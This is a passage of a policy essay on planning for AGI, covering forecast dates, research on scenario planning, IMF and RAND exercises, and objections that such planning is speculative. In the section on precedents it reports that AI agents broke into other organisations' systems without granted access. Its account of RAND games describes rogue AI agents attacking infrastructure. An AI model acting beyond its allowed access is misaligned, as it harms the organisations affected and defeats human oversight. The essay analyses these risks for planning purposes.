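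Ord expects something of the kind in 2027, because so many people have heard of *AI 2027* and so many news outlets reported it as a firm prediction. In the discussion of Ord's essay, a co-author of *AI 2027* explained that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing, and that by the time he moved it to 2028, changing the nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work. A reader thought a year between 2028 and 2030 would have kept the story useful for longer. Another replied that experts should warn people about a serious risk that could come much sooner than they expect, even if it is less than 50 percent likely.

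A minister can give that warning without predicting a specific arrival year. Ord suggests telling policymakers that leading forecasters can't rule out AI of this kind before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. The minister could also say in advance what the government will do if 2030 passes without AGI, such as moving half the staff working on early arrival to the slower reforms. Her successor could then explain that the plan had allowed for AGI not arriving by 2030.

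## Evidence on whether scenario planning works

A government can choose sensible dates, write good scenarios and still gain nothing from them. Advocates of scenario planning claim that it changes what planners believe about the future, that it changes what they decide, and that these decisions lead to better outcomes. Each claim needs its own evidence, because an official can change her mind without changing her plans, or change her plans for the worse. Researchers have some evidence about beliefs and decisions but very little about outcomes, which matter most to anyone who says that leaders have a duty to plan.

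### Beliefs

People are usually too sure of their forecasts. When researchers ask people for a range they are 90 percent sure contains the right answer, the answer falls outside it much more often than one time in ten. Scenario planners hope that imagining several futures will make people less certain.

Paul Schoemaker, a management scholar, tested scenario planning in experiments published in 1993. MBA students estimated figures related to strategic issues they had chosen, such as a company's profit margin or market share, and gave a range around each estimate. After using scenarios, they gave wider ranges. Schoemaker thought that one bias, the conjunction fallacy, was counteracting another, overconfidence, because a detailed story about an unexpected future can weaken people's confidence in the future they expected.

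Three years later, Kuhn and Sniezek found the opposite. They asked psychology undergraduates to forecast quantities such as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate 50 years ahead. Students who had used one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) points to two differences that might explain the conflict. Schoemaker's students knew more about their subject, and he had no control group. Without one, nobody can tell whether the scenarios widened the students' ranges or the students would have widened them anyway when asked a second time.

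The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that scenarios can distort experts' probability estimates. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), his long study of how well experts predict world events, he had experts work through scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada, where Quebec might have seceded. As they considered how each outcome could come about, they gave the outcomes higher probabilities, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100 percent. The effect was strongest among the flexible, self-critical thinkers Tetlock calls "foxes", who were otherwise the better forecasters.

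The same thing could easily happen in the labour ministry. Suppose an official gives mass unemployment by 2035 a 20 percent chance. A colleague then asks her about each route to it separately. She gives 12 percent to AGI that employers adopt quickly, 10 percent to lesser AI that spreads through offices, and 8 percent to a crash after AI investors lose their money. Her total is now 30 percent, though she has learned nothing new about the labour market. The higher figure might be better if she had forgotten the crash the first time. To check, her colleague could ask her to do the same for the ways mass unemployment could be avoided. If her estimate for avoiding it rises from 80 to 90 percent, her probabilities add up to 120 percent, and she has to reduce at least one of them.

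Tetlock's finding is less of a problem for planners who use scenarios only to test plans. But they still have to judge whether the futures in which a plan fails are likely enough to worry about, and they will probably judge this badly just after a day-long workshop spent imagining those futures. A ministry could ask forecasters who took no part in the workshop to estimate the likelihoods instead.

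### Decisions

Students in an experiment have little at stake, but Phadnis and colleagues studied people whose advice would inform real investments. The study took place in three one-day workshops at American transport agencies, which were deciding what roads, railways and ports the region would need over the next 30 years. The participants included freight company executives, government planners and academics.

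Before seeing any scenario, each expert filled in a questionnaire on whether the agency should make each investment and how certain they were. The researchers then assigned the experts to scenarios at random, keeping a similar mix of professions in each group. In the morning, each group studied its scenario, divided 100 points among the investments that would be useful in it, and vetoed one to three that would be wasteful. In the afternoon, the groups compared results across the scenarios. The experts filled in the same questionnaire at the end of the morning and again at the end of the afternoon.

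| Workshop | What the experts judged | Answers compared | Change by the end of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| State transport department | 16 investments | 343 | 55% of answers changed, but overall confidence stayed about the same |
| Ocean port | 15 investments | 285 | 69.5% of answers changed, and average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4% |
| Federal transport agency | How to invest in 13 kinds of infrastructure | 351 | Choices of the least flexible strategy fell from 65% to 50% |

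So the scenarios did not change these experts' average confidence, a result that matches neither of the earlier experiments. The change at the federal agency is more useful to a planner, because support for the second most flexible strategy almost doubled there, from 12 to 23 percent. The least flexible strategy was to commit to specific projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside for a type of infrastructure and choose projects later.

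The morning results suggest that studying a single scenario can skew people's judgement. At the port, experts changed 288 of 404 answers after doing so. Where their group had judged an investment useful in that scenario, 63 percent of the changes were in its favour, compared with 47 percent across all investments. Where the group had judged it wasteful, 69 percent of the changes went against it, compared with 53 percent overall. Yet the questionnaire asked about the next 30 years in general, and each expert had been assigned a scenario at random. A minister who reads only *AI 2027* may likewise come to favour whatever would help in that scenario, however likely it is. Experts were least likely to change the answers they had been surest of, changing only about 36 percent of them in the first two workshops.

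These results are weaker than they appear. The agencies wanted advice from everyone, so there was no control group. A day's discussion with well-informed colleagues might have changed many answers without any scenarios, and some changes were probably noise. Experts at the port changed more of their answers, but their questionnaire measured certainty on seven levels instead of four, which would register smaller shifts. At the federal agency, 27 people gave all 351 answers, but the statistical test treated the answers as independent, so it overstates the certainty of the result. The questionnaire also told participants there which strategies were more flexible.

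Preferring flexibility isn't always an improvement, because keeping options open, as the adaptive plan for AGI does, helps only if a warning comes in time.

Reviews of the wider literature mostly find that researchers haven't tested scenario planning well. *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis* (Frith and Tapinos, 2020) notes that most authors describe how to do scenario planning and assert that it works, but rarely show how its recommended features produce results. *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention* (Balarezo and Nielsen, 2017) found a literature with much practical relevance but little rigour, in which many accounts were written by practitioners who had reason to be favourable. Oliver (2023), who runs scenario exercises for organisations, considers the evidence tenuous that organisations use the results in their strategies.

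Climate planners have probably done the most to collect their experience with scenario planning. *Scenario planning for climate adaptation and management* (Oriol, Jorns and colleagues, 2024) combines four systematic reviews of exercises in which local people and officials build scenarios together. Much of the effort went into standardising the method, because practitioners run it in so many ways that their results are hard to compare. Standardising a method doesn't show that it works, however. *Emerging lessons on how participatory scenario planning can support sustainable land management* (Pusingha, Marchant and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 more papers and still describes the method's effectiveness as "underexplored".

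The European Environment Agency looked at 52 studies that evaluated scenario work and asked why good scenarios often fail to change policy. Some scenarios contained nothing the policymakers needed. Others lacked support from the people who would have to act on them, or had no proper place in the organisation's own planning. An experiment that ends with a questionnaire on the afternoon of the workshop would miss these failures, because they occur later.

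### Shell and the oil shock of 1973

The usual evidence that scenario planning improves outcomes comes from Shell, whose planners described an oil supply crisis before it happened. According to Futures Garden's *Scenario Planning*, the company reportedly rose from seventh to second place among the large oil companies, but scholars dispute whether the scenarios were the cause.

There are good reasons to doubt that scenario planning explains Shell's gains on its competitors. The best-known account is Wack's own. His team also forecast the crisis well, judging it nearly certain, and a rival with an equally good oil analyst but no scenarios might have prepared just as well. Producing countries also took over many Western oilfields in the 1970s, and a company that depended less on those fields would have gained on its competitors without any planning.

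Wack's defenders can answer that a forecast alone would not have been enough, because managers tend to ignore forecasts that contradict their experience, and that the scenarios helped Shell's managers recognise the crisis and react sooner. This is plausible and fits Wack's report that managers did little with the first sets of scenarios. But to confirm it, somebody would have to identify the decisions that Shell made differently because of the scenarios and estimate what they were worth.

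Shell's planners had expected the disruption in 1975, two years too late. If their scenarios did help, that is encouraging for anyone planning for AGI, because it suggests that preparation can be useful even when the expected date is wrong.

A comparison of many companies would be better evidence than one success. Phadnis and colleagues cite a survey in which 38 percent of the thousand largest American companies said they were using scenario planning by 1981. If it worked, companies that used it should have done better than the others. In 2001, Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis found that firms using scenarios grew faster and earned higher profits. But strong firms can more easily afford planners, so success may have led to the planning. Researchers also struggle to repeat the comparison because companies seldom publish how they plan.

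### Britain's plans for a pandemic

Britain had spent years planning for a pandemic before Covid-19, and in 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked it second among 195 countries for preparedness. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report (July 2024) concluded that the country had been ill prepared and that the government's planning had failed its citizens.

British officials had prepared for influenza. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and assumed that nobody could stop a new flu virus from spreading, so it concentrated on treating the sick and coping with the deaths. For other new infectious diseases, the official risk assessments expected a few hundred deaths at most. As a result, Britain had no system for testing, tracing and isolating people that could be expanded to the whole population, and ministers had not worked out what a lockdown would involve. They largely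 abandoned the 2011 strategy once the Covid-19 pandemic began.

The Inquiry blamed this partly on the habit of assessing each risk through a single "reasonable worst case". It recommended that officials use a wider range of scenarios and consider how to prevent a disaster as well as how to cope with one. A labour ministry that planned only for "Rapid replacement" would repeat the mistake. It might build a system for paying millions of unemployed office workers but, if "Idle capability" happened instead, have nothing to offer school-leavers who can't find a first job.

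The government had already tried a second scenario, so more scenarios would not have been enough. In February 2016, in Exercise Alice, health officials practised their response to an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus. They asked for a plan comparing quarantine with self-isolation, which would have been useful against Covid-19 four years later. That October, more than 900 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a severe flu pandemic, which showed that existing plans could not cope. Most of its 22 recommendations were still unfinished when Covid-19 arrived. Officials had put some of the work aside to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

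One useful result of the flu planning was a bill of emergency powers that officials had drafted for an influenza pandemic. The government based the Coronavirus Act on it, and Parliament passed the Act in under a week in March 2020. Most of the draft's powers didn't depend on which virus came. It had also cost little to prepare, whereas a testing system would have needed laboratories, staff and money every year.

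This is a serious problem for a duty limited to planning. Britain's ministers could say they had assessed the risk, written a strategy and held exercises, but they had not paid for much of the preparation those exercises recommended. If leaders owe the public a plan because it might protect people, they also owe a decision on what the plan recommends. A minister can fairly refuse to fund a recommendation, but she should have to say so, give her reasons and name someone to review it later. Otherwise the exercise can leave everyone believing they are prepared, as the 2019 ranking did.

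The Inquiry can't show how many deaths better planning would have prevented. Its members knew which disease had come, and hindsight makes almost any gap look obvious. Some countries, including South Korea, did better after building large testing systems, but South Korea had learned from a real MERS outbreak in 2015. A deadly outbreak may persuade a finance ministry to pay for laboratories when a three-day exercise would not.

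### The IMF's workshop on AI

The IMF held its workshop with the University of Virginia on 10 and 11 December 2025. The second day was a scenario exercise for about 50 people, roughly two-thirds of them IMF staff. The others came from universities, research organisations, the US Federal Reserve and Google DeepMind. The participants worked in six groups, each with one scenario and a few subjects such as jobs, trade or financial stability. In one session they assumed that governments would keep their present policies, and in the next they considered how governments might respond.

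Both scenarios assumed that AI would match human experts within five years and would be able to do most mental and physical work by the early 2030s. The IMF took this pace from the heads of leading AI companies, and Barhoumi and colleagues acknowledge that it is much faster than most economists' forecasts imply. The scenarios differed in how quickly AI was adopted. In the slower one, regulation, public hostility and a shortage of infrastructure hold AI back, and investors start to doubt the companies' promises in 2027. In the "runaway" one, robots build more robots and some firms have few employees or none.

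Besides the strain on taxes and benefits, the groups saw dangers to banks. Households that lose their wages may stop repaying loans, and investors may borrow heavily to build data centres that soon lose their value. In the slower scenario, the groups expected licences, unions and political influence to protect older workers while younger ones lost out. Their recommendations included tracking AI adoption in near real time, collecting data on how far banks depend on AI investments, and updating the scenarios regularly. They advised against a simple tax on robots.

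The shared assumption let participants concentrate on diffusion instead of arguing about the arrival date, but it also meant that nobody examined a future in which AI stalls. The exercise therefore can't show which preparations would be wasted if that happened. The scenario labels have the same fault as Korinek's. Barhoumi and colleagues write that policymakers can't assume a single "baseline" future, yet they call the slower scenario "baseline diffusion".

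The workshop's organisers wanted new ideas, and they seem to have got some. They do not report asking participants the same questions before and after, so it is unclear whether anyone changed their mind. There is also no evidence yet that the workshop has improved the IMF's advice to any country.

### RAND's games

RAND has run far more exercises than anyone else. Its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports hundreds of "Day After" simulations. Usually, 10 to 16 people meet for two hours with no preparation. They face a crisis, discuss what to do, and then learn how the crisis has developed. In many of the simulations, they play the senior members of the US National Security Council.

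| Games | Dates | What the players faced |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 | An economic crisis, or its effects on business and civil society |
| 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 | One of five scenarios, including "Business and Civil Society", "Cyber Surprise" and "Remote Control" |
| 17 | October 2025 to February 2026 | Crises set in Europe, or games held there |
| 7 | June 2025 to April 2026 | A Chinese influence campaign that ends in attacks on American AI infrastructure |
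| 4 | Two months from spring 2025 | A cyberattack by AI agents that nobody controls |

The rows can't be added together because some games may appear in more than one. The two sets of 26 games share a scenario and much of the same period, and the European set may overlap with them as well. RAND used the mixed set of 26 to ask what institutions would need if technical control, economic stability and public trust in authority all came under threat. It asked players of the 17 European games similar questions about Europe. A separate set of ten games on an AI-designed virus had 119 participants.

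The four games about uncontrolled AI agents best show how the method works. In the first part, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the players' advice depended heavily on whom they suspected. They wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if the attacker was China, but wanted China's help in shutting down networks if it was an AI agent acting alone. The United States could hardly do both. The players then looked for steps that would be useful whoever was to blame, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. This was in effect a search for a robust plan, though the unknown was the attacker's identity rather than the arrival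 date.

They also found that they didn't know which systems the government could switch off, or how. They asked for secure backup communications, a response plan written before the crisis, and a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly.

Players in the economic games included former officials, business and civil society leaders, AI policy experts and researchers from the United States, Europe and Asia. In nearly every game, players feared that AGI would displace workers faster than unemployment benefits or retraining could respond. They also worried that a few AI companies could become powerful enough to resist governments. The RAND report recommends monitoring the job market in real time and authorising emergency spending in advance, so that payments begin when job losses pass a set threshold. It also recommends that governments be able to test AI models without relying on the companies,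 and that they try out shorter working weeks or a basic income before they need them.

Players in the seven games about foreign influence included former federal officials, academics, law students and RAND researchers. They struggled to distinguish protest from foreign interference quickly enough to respond. They also noticed that state and local officials might have to handle the first attacks without clear communication from the federal government. The recommendations include naming who leads when a crisis crosses state borders and agreeing with allies on how to identify an attacker.

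Several of these themes, especially the pressure on taxes and benefits, also came up in the IMF's workshop. But RAND's president gave the workshop's opening lecture and RAND researchers took part, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

RAND's method also affects what the games can find. Notetakers use a standard form to record the issues that players raise and the capabilities and "playbooks" (ready-made response plans) that they want, so a game will almost always produce a list of things the government lacks. Players still choose what goes on the list, which makes it informative that they kept asking who had carried out the attack. But the list doesn't show whether the items are worth their cost, since the players don't have to pay for them.

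The writers also prepare the second part of the crisis in advance, usually making it worse, so players can't learn whether their first response would have worked. Rich Girven, who works on the games, compares them to the feedback that keeps a machine under control. The comparison is only partly right, because a thermostat measures the room's actual temperature, while players get their feedback from one another and the scenario writers.

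Each player normally sees one scenario, and Phadnis and colleagues found that one scenario is enough to shift experts' judgement towards whatever would be useful in it. A player who has spent two hours on a simulated cyberattack will probably recommend cyber defences. The games are also set only 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world otherwise like today's, so advice drawn from them may not apply to AGI that arrives in 2040.

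In the four games about uncontrolled agents, 33 of the 50 players were analysts from RAND and similar organisations. The other 17 were current or former officials, 11 of them in a single game. That mix is reasonable for exploring a problem, but it makes the games weaker evidence of how a real National Security Council would behave.

A different group, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), reported similar experience in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, which draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising over four years. In these games, races to build AI repeatedly made the world less stable, and cooperation between countries helped to prevent catastrophe. The paper relies on what the facilitators remembered and thought important. Facilitators who have watched dozens of games may notice patterns that a newcomer would miss, but they also know what the game's designers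 expected to happen.

These reports all record what participants thought, and none shows that an exercise led anyone to make a better decision later. Their findings are best used as questions to investigate. For example, if players don't know who has the authority to shut down a network of delivery robots, a lawyer can find out in a week whether anybody does.

### A study that could show better decisions

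RAND could begin with the games it already runs. It could invite twice as many people as it needs, then randomly assign half to play and half to spend the same two hours discussing a written briefing on the same crisis. Both groups would then divide an imaginary budget among cyber defence, emergency benefits, testing of AI models and ordinary services. Six months later, the researchers would repeat the budget exercise and find out what the participants' organisations had changed. This would show whether the game affects decisions more than reading and discussion do, but not whether it improves them.

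To test whether scenario planning works, researchers need institutions that face similar problems and a test with a measurable result. Local councils would be suitable, since England has about 300 of them. Half of the councils in the study would develop scenarios for the effects of AI and revise their emergency plans. The other half would spend as much time and money revising their plans in the usual way, with equally good advisers. Without the second group, researchers couldn't tell whether any benefit came from the scenarios or just from paying attention to the subject.

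A year later, every council would face a surprise exercise. For example, a large employer might dismiss thousands of office workers in the same week that hackers disable the council's payment system. The exercise's writers must not have seen any council's scenarios, and the exercise should describe a future that none of those scenarios covers. Councils that did well only in futures they had rehearsed would have the same weakness as Britain's flu plans. Assessors who didn't know which councils had used scenarios would record how soon each council made its first emergency payment, how many eligible people it missed, and whether its staff had the legal authority they needed.

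The number of councils required depends on how large an effect the researchers hope to find. For the usual standards of statistical proof, each half needs roughly

16 ÷ *d*²

councils, where *d* is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual councils vary. If scores typically vary by 10 points and scenario planning adds 5, *d* is 0.5 and each half needs 64 councils, or 128 in all. If it adds only 2.5 points, each half needs 256, and England doesn't have enough councils. So a trial like this could detect a substantial benefit but might miss a small one.

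The researchers should also track how many of their plans the councils fund. If the councils with scenarios wrote better plans but funded no more of them than the others did, they would repeat what happened after Exercise Cygnus. Over the following years, the study could compare how both groups handled real cyberattacks and factory closures. This comparison would be more convincing than any exercise, but such events would happen too rarely and unevenly to rely on alone.

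A government can test whether scenario planning works without delaying it. It can't run exercises for every council at once, so it can draw lots to decide which councils go first and compare them with those still waiting. The results would take two or three years, and by then AGI might already exist if the earliest forecasts are right. Results from councils also may not apply to a head of government, and no trial can test plans against AGI before it exists.

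## The objection that planning for AGI is speculative

Critics call planning for AGI speculative for different reasons. Some think "AGI" doesn't name anything definite enough to plan for, while others think planners treat a bare possibility as a present problem. Others say that there is no evidence about AGI, or that the world it creates would be too strange for any plan made today to be useful. A planner could answer one of these objections and still be open to another.

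### Whether AGI is a definite enough event

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that nobody could act on the arrival of AGI. They contrast it with the atomic bomb. The engineers of the Manhattan Project knew they had succeeded because the bomb exploded, and its use immediately affected the war. Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody will be able to tell when a company has built AGI, and that its arrival will have few immediate consequences.

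They sort definitions of AGI by what each one measures, and find a fault in each kind:

| What the definition measures | Example | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on the world | AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work | The result depends on what people let AI do, so nobody can test for it in a laboratory |
| Inner workings | AI understands, reasons and plans as people do | Nobody can observe this reliably, and large effects may come first |
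| Test results | AI reaches a set score in exams | Developers can train AI to pass the test without making it useful |

OpenAI's definition, which Sarma and colleagues largely share, belongs in the top row. Whether AI can outperform medical researchers, for example, depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients. If they refuse, AI can't do the whole job, no matter how capable it is.

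AI's abilities are also uneven. It can beat any human at some tasks and miss things a toddler understands, so useful products may reach different occupations many years apart. In the labour ministry's case, no single arrival date would be right if AI replaced most bookkeepers by 2028 and most translators by 2031 but never replaced nurses.

Microsoft and OpenAI seem to have stopped relying on the term AGI in their contract. For years, the contract let OpenAI's board declare that it had achieved AGI and withdraw Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. According to *Why there is no AGI*, a post in a personal newsletter, the companies have now replaced that clause with a fixed date in 2032. A government can't do the same, because it needs to pay benefits when people lose their jobs rather than in a year it chose beforehand.

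In the Forethought essay, Ord replies that a vague concept can still be useful. He imagines hikers who see a mountain rising through the clouds and climb it. The air turns hazy, then thick, then clear again, and they can't say exactly when they entered or left the cloud. They were still right to plan for it by roping themselves together, since they expected to see poorly, and by bringing cameras for the view from above.

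Ord compares approaching AGI to hiking up into a cloud, and he admits that the concept of being inside the cloud is more useful to the hikers on the ground than at the cloud's edge, where the boundary blurs. He thinks the boundary of AGI is already blurring, since a February 2026 article in *Nature* argued that today's leading systems count as AGI. He would set the bar higher but finds the question debatable. If he is right, AGI was a better planning concept in 2016 than it is now. A ministry now gains more by asking which jobs AI can do, and at what price, than by asking whether AGI has arrived.

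The hiker analogy addresses the complaint about vagueness, but not the claim that little follows from AGI. Hikers have reason to prepare for a cloud because they see less inside it, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AGI brings any comparable change. They think its economic effects depend on diffusion, which takes decades. They also think its dangers depend less on its capability than on its power, meaning what people allow it to do, such as ordering materials or acting on the internet. A planner can accept much of this and still prepare, because gradual effects may be large. But anyone who plans for a sudden shock has to give a reason to expect one beyond the word "AGI".

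Sarma and colleagues advise comparing several imperfect signals instead of relying on one measure, which avoids most of the difficulty. Without defining AGI, the ministry could track the cost of having AI process an insurance claim, the number of insurers that let it do so unsupervised, and the number of vacancies for claims staff. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does show that no law, budget or contract should take effect "when AGI arrives". The term can stay as the heading of a scenario if the text underneath describes what AI can do, who uses it and when.

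### From "if" to "then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, criticised a habit of argument he found in debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement. It has three steps:

1. If a certain technology existed, it would raise a serious problem.
2. The technology is coming.
3. So people must deal with the problem now.

The first step may well be true, but the second needs evidence, and the speaker assumes it without giving any. A possibility is then treated as an urgent problem. Nordmann's clearest example concerns ageing. If doctors could stop people ageing, withholding the treatment might amount to murder. When the speaker drops the "if", anyone who doubts that the research will succeed seems to be complicit in murder, although nobody knows how to stop ageing.

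Extrapolating a trend can hide the same step. Nordmann cites the minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. The patients could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 a few years later, and the minutes noted that at this rate they might communicate as fast as natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that steering a device by concentrating differs from transmitting a thought, so progress in the first need not lead to the second. His warning applies to anyone who extends the trend in METR's measurements of software tasks to every kind of job.

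In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption that could prove false, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann replied that being unable to rule something out is not a reason to take it seriously. He was right that this alone isn't enough, because people can't rule out an alien invasion either. But he also accused Bostrom of treating the two outcomes as equally likely, which Bostrom doesn't do in the passage Nordmann quotes. A planner needs only a chance that isn't negligible, and forecasters have since given reasons, though weak ones, to think AGI has one.

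Nordmann objected only to some kinds of concern about the future. He accepted action on global warming because people had first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, without assuming any scientific breakthrough, and then looked for ways to slow it. Planning for AGI can't fully meet this standard, because nobody knows whether present methods will lead to AGI.

Rebecca Roache, another philosopher, replied in 2008 that if ethicists avoided speculation, scientific progress would have no ethical guidance, and some of the most important projects in ethics would be off limits. She thought the argument about speculation distracted from deciding what matters most, and pointed out that a severe enough outcome can be worth preparing for even if it is unlikely. Taken alone, that last point is open to Pascal's mugging, but it is sound when the outcome has a substantial chance of happening.

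Nordmann, in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, answered that he objected to supposing a future in order to prepare for its effects. He accepted thought experiments, because the people who use them know that they are only supposing. Scenario planners suppose futures in order to prepare for them, so calling their scenarios thought experiments doesn't answer his criticism.

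Leaders have a better defence if their scenarios include a future without AGI. The labour ministry has two such scenarios, and its plan sets out payments that it will make only if job losses pass a certain level. The spending therefore stays conditional until something observable happens. RAND's eight scenarios all assume that AGI is developed, and both of the IMF's assume that AI matches human experts within five years. Anyone who used either set to justify spending would have taken Nordmann's second step.

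Even with a balanced set of scenarios, planners can forget that one forecast depends on another. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ministry gives AGI by 2030 a 30 percent chance. If it arrives by then, there is a 40 percent chance that employers adopt it within three years, and if they do, a 50 percent chance that too few new jobs replace the old ones. The chance of mass unemployment by this route is then 6 percent (0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5). A minister who remembers only the first figure will think the chance is 30 percent, which is five times too high. A 6 percent chance still justifies a contingency plan, but the ministry should show all three figures whenever it asks for money.

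### Planning without precedents

A plan for AGI may rest on little more than its writers' imagination, because nobody has observed an undisputed case of AGI and some past predictions of it have failed. A ministry planning for AGI has no records like those that show fire brigades roughly how often warehouses burn and which equipment puts the fires out.

But people also plan for events that have never happened in quite the form they prepare for. Nordmann's later paper mentions firefighters who train for an airliner crashing into a nuclear power station, and pilots who practise for an engine failure in the middle of a thunderstorm. He thinks this is reasonable because versions of these events have happened before. Planes have crashed and reactors have failed, though the combination may be new.

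Sarma and colleagues compare AGI with a war over Taiwan. Military planners can study past invasions, measure the strait and count the ships on each side. Their main uncertainty is whether a government will decide to attack. Nobody yet knows whether AGI can be built with present methods. The comparison therefore supports planning under uncertainty, but it doesn't show that the evidence about AGI is equally good.

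A planner can still divide AGI's possible effects into parts and ask which have precedents:

| Feared event | Has a version of it happened? | What a planner can study |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents break into computer networks | Yes, in 2026 | The incidents themselves, and ordinary cyberattacks |
| Foreign users lose access to a leading AI model | Yes, in 2026 | The US order to Anthropic in June, later reversed |
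| A region loses much of its office work | Partly | Towns that lost a mine or a large factory |
| AI builds better versions of itself without human help | No | Early signs inside AI companies |
| Most paid work disappears everywhere | No | Very little |

The events of 2026 did most to change the top row. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, so a government planning for such break-ins no longer has to imagine one. The break-ins also count against the idea that AI has only the power people choose to give it, because those organisations had not given the agents access. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the companies had controlled the agents badly, and that the remedy is stricter limits on what each system can access.

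Some of the sceptics' evidence has also gone out of date. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relied partly on leading models' weak performance on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that people find easy. In July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's model of that name scored 97.5 percent on the original version.

In their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor repeated a prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity isn't necessarily against the donor's interests, so the prediction may still hold, but that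 seems less likely now.

None of this shows that AGI is near. A model can solve every puzzle in a set and still be of little use to a hospital, and a break-in by AI agents is almost no evidence about whether employers will replace their accountants. There was also no example in 2026 of an economy adjusting to AI that can do most jobs.

Much depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI, which then does the same. AI Snake Oil describes many obstacles to it, including the cost of computing and the need to gather real-world data, but also calls for early-warning systems in case this view is wrong. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) defended the "normal technology" view on the condition that no discontinuity occurs. One part of the talk is titled "Why I'm not losing sleep over recursive self-improvement", but in an introduction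 reprinted by Machine Learning Times (2026), he says people should take the possibility seriously. Anthropic reports that Claude leads 26 percent of its research. An early-warning system would track this kind of figure, but someone outside the company would need to check it.

The lack of evidence is therefore a serious objection to detailed plans for the bottom two rows. Anyone who describes a world without paid work is mostly guessing and should say so. But the lack of evidence is a poor objection to planning for cyberattacks by AI agents.

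### Plans for a world nobody can picture

Narayanan and Kapoor compare the present to the start of the Industrial Revolution. People then could have thought usefully about what an industrial world would look like, but trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. By the same reasoning, officials who write detailed rules today for the world after AGI will probably get most of them wrong.

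Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, takes the comparison to mean that new AI safety laws would be premature because they would aim at the wrong targets. That goes further than the original passage. Narayanan and Kapoor had already described a world with AI far more advanced than today's, and called it futile to look beyond that world. The review's quotation replaces their reference to that world with a bracketed phrase about AI reaching "superintelligence", so they seem to reject preparing for advanced AI in general.

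Nordmann adds that people in a transformed world will have different values because they will have grown used to the technology. A government planning for 2045 might aim to get everyone back into a job when many people no longer want one. He considers it paternalistic to judge their world by present standards.

Nordmann still thinks institutions can prepare without knowing the future if they adapt and learn quickly. He describes physics students who had to run across a basketball court and drop a ball so that it would bounce on a marked spot. They knew the law of inertia, but many let go directly above the spot and missed. Basketball players manage without the law because they have practised. He argues that trying too hard to picture the future can even hurt, because policymakers who expected the newest inventions to decide the energy supply overlooked fracking, an old idea.

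This objection defeats many detailed plans, but not the case for building a good deal of general capacity. Suppose the labour ministry drafts a rule that pays £900 a month to accountants whom AI has replaced. The rule works only if accountancy is still a separate occupation, officials can tell why someone lost a job, and £900 still buys roughly what it does now. A secure register of residents, with a reliable way to send them money, depends on far fewer assumptions. Similarly, in Britain's pandemic planning, ministers dropped the strategy for influenza but could use the draft emergency powers.

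General capacity can fail too. The register is useless if an attack has disabled the banks, and expert testers can do little if AI companies refuse them access. If AI took control away from governments altogether, probably none of the ministry's preparations would help.

The objection is also much weaker for early arrival dates. If AGI arrives in 2028, most of today's laws, agencies and companies will still exist, so a detailed plan written now could fit. The same plan would almost certainly not fit the circumstances of 2045. An early arrival is therefore easier to plan for in detail, though it may be less likely and people tend to regard it as the more speculative scenario. A ministry could write detailed instructions for the next two or three years, rewrite them every year, and spend any money it sets aside for later dates on staff, records and legal powers.

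### Resilience with no plan for AGI

In their original essay, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor recommend "resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risks" and treat reducing uncertainty as a major aim of policy. They warn that drastic measures to control superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, whose likely harms include inequality. In the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they describe resilience as the ability to react quickly to unforeseen effects, without relying on predictions or trying to prevent every harm.

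This approach is useful whatever anyone believes about AGI. A hospital whose staff can work without computers is safer from AI agents, ordinary hackers and power cuts. The record of predictions about AI's social effects also supports the approach. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened, while the spread of AI companions and some harmful effects of chatbots that flatter their users had surprised most observers. They found the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 story "eerily accurate", but said he had conceded that its predictions about society were mostly wrong.

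They also refuse to write scenarios. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what 2027 would look like, they said it would look much like 2025. When asked about 2035 or 2045, they say people's choices could produce radically different futures. That is a good reason not to write a forecast, but it is also the usual reason to write several scenarios.

In practice the two approaches recommend many of the same steps:

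| Step | Resilience with no plan for AGI | Scenario planning |
|---|---|---|
| Protect hospitals, water and networks from cyberattack | Yes | Yes |
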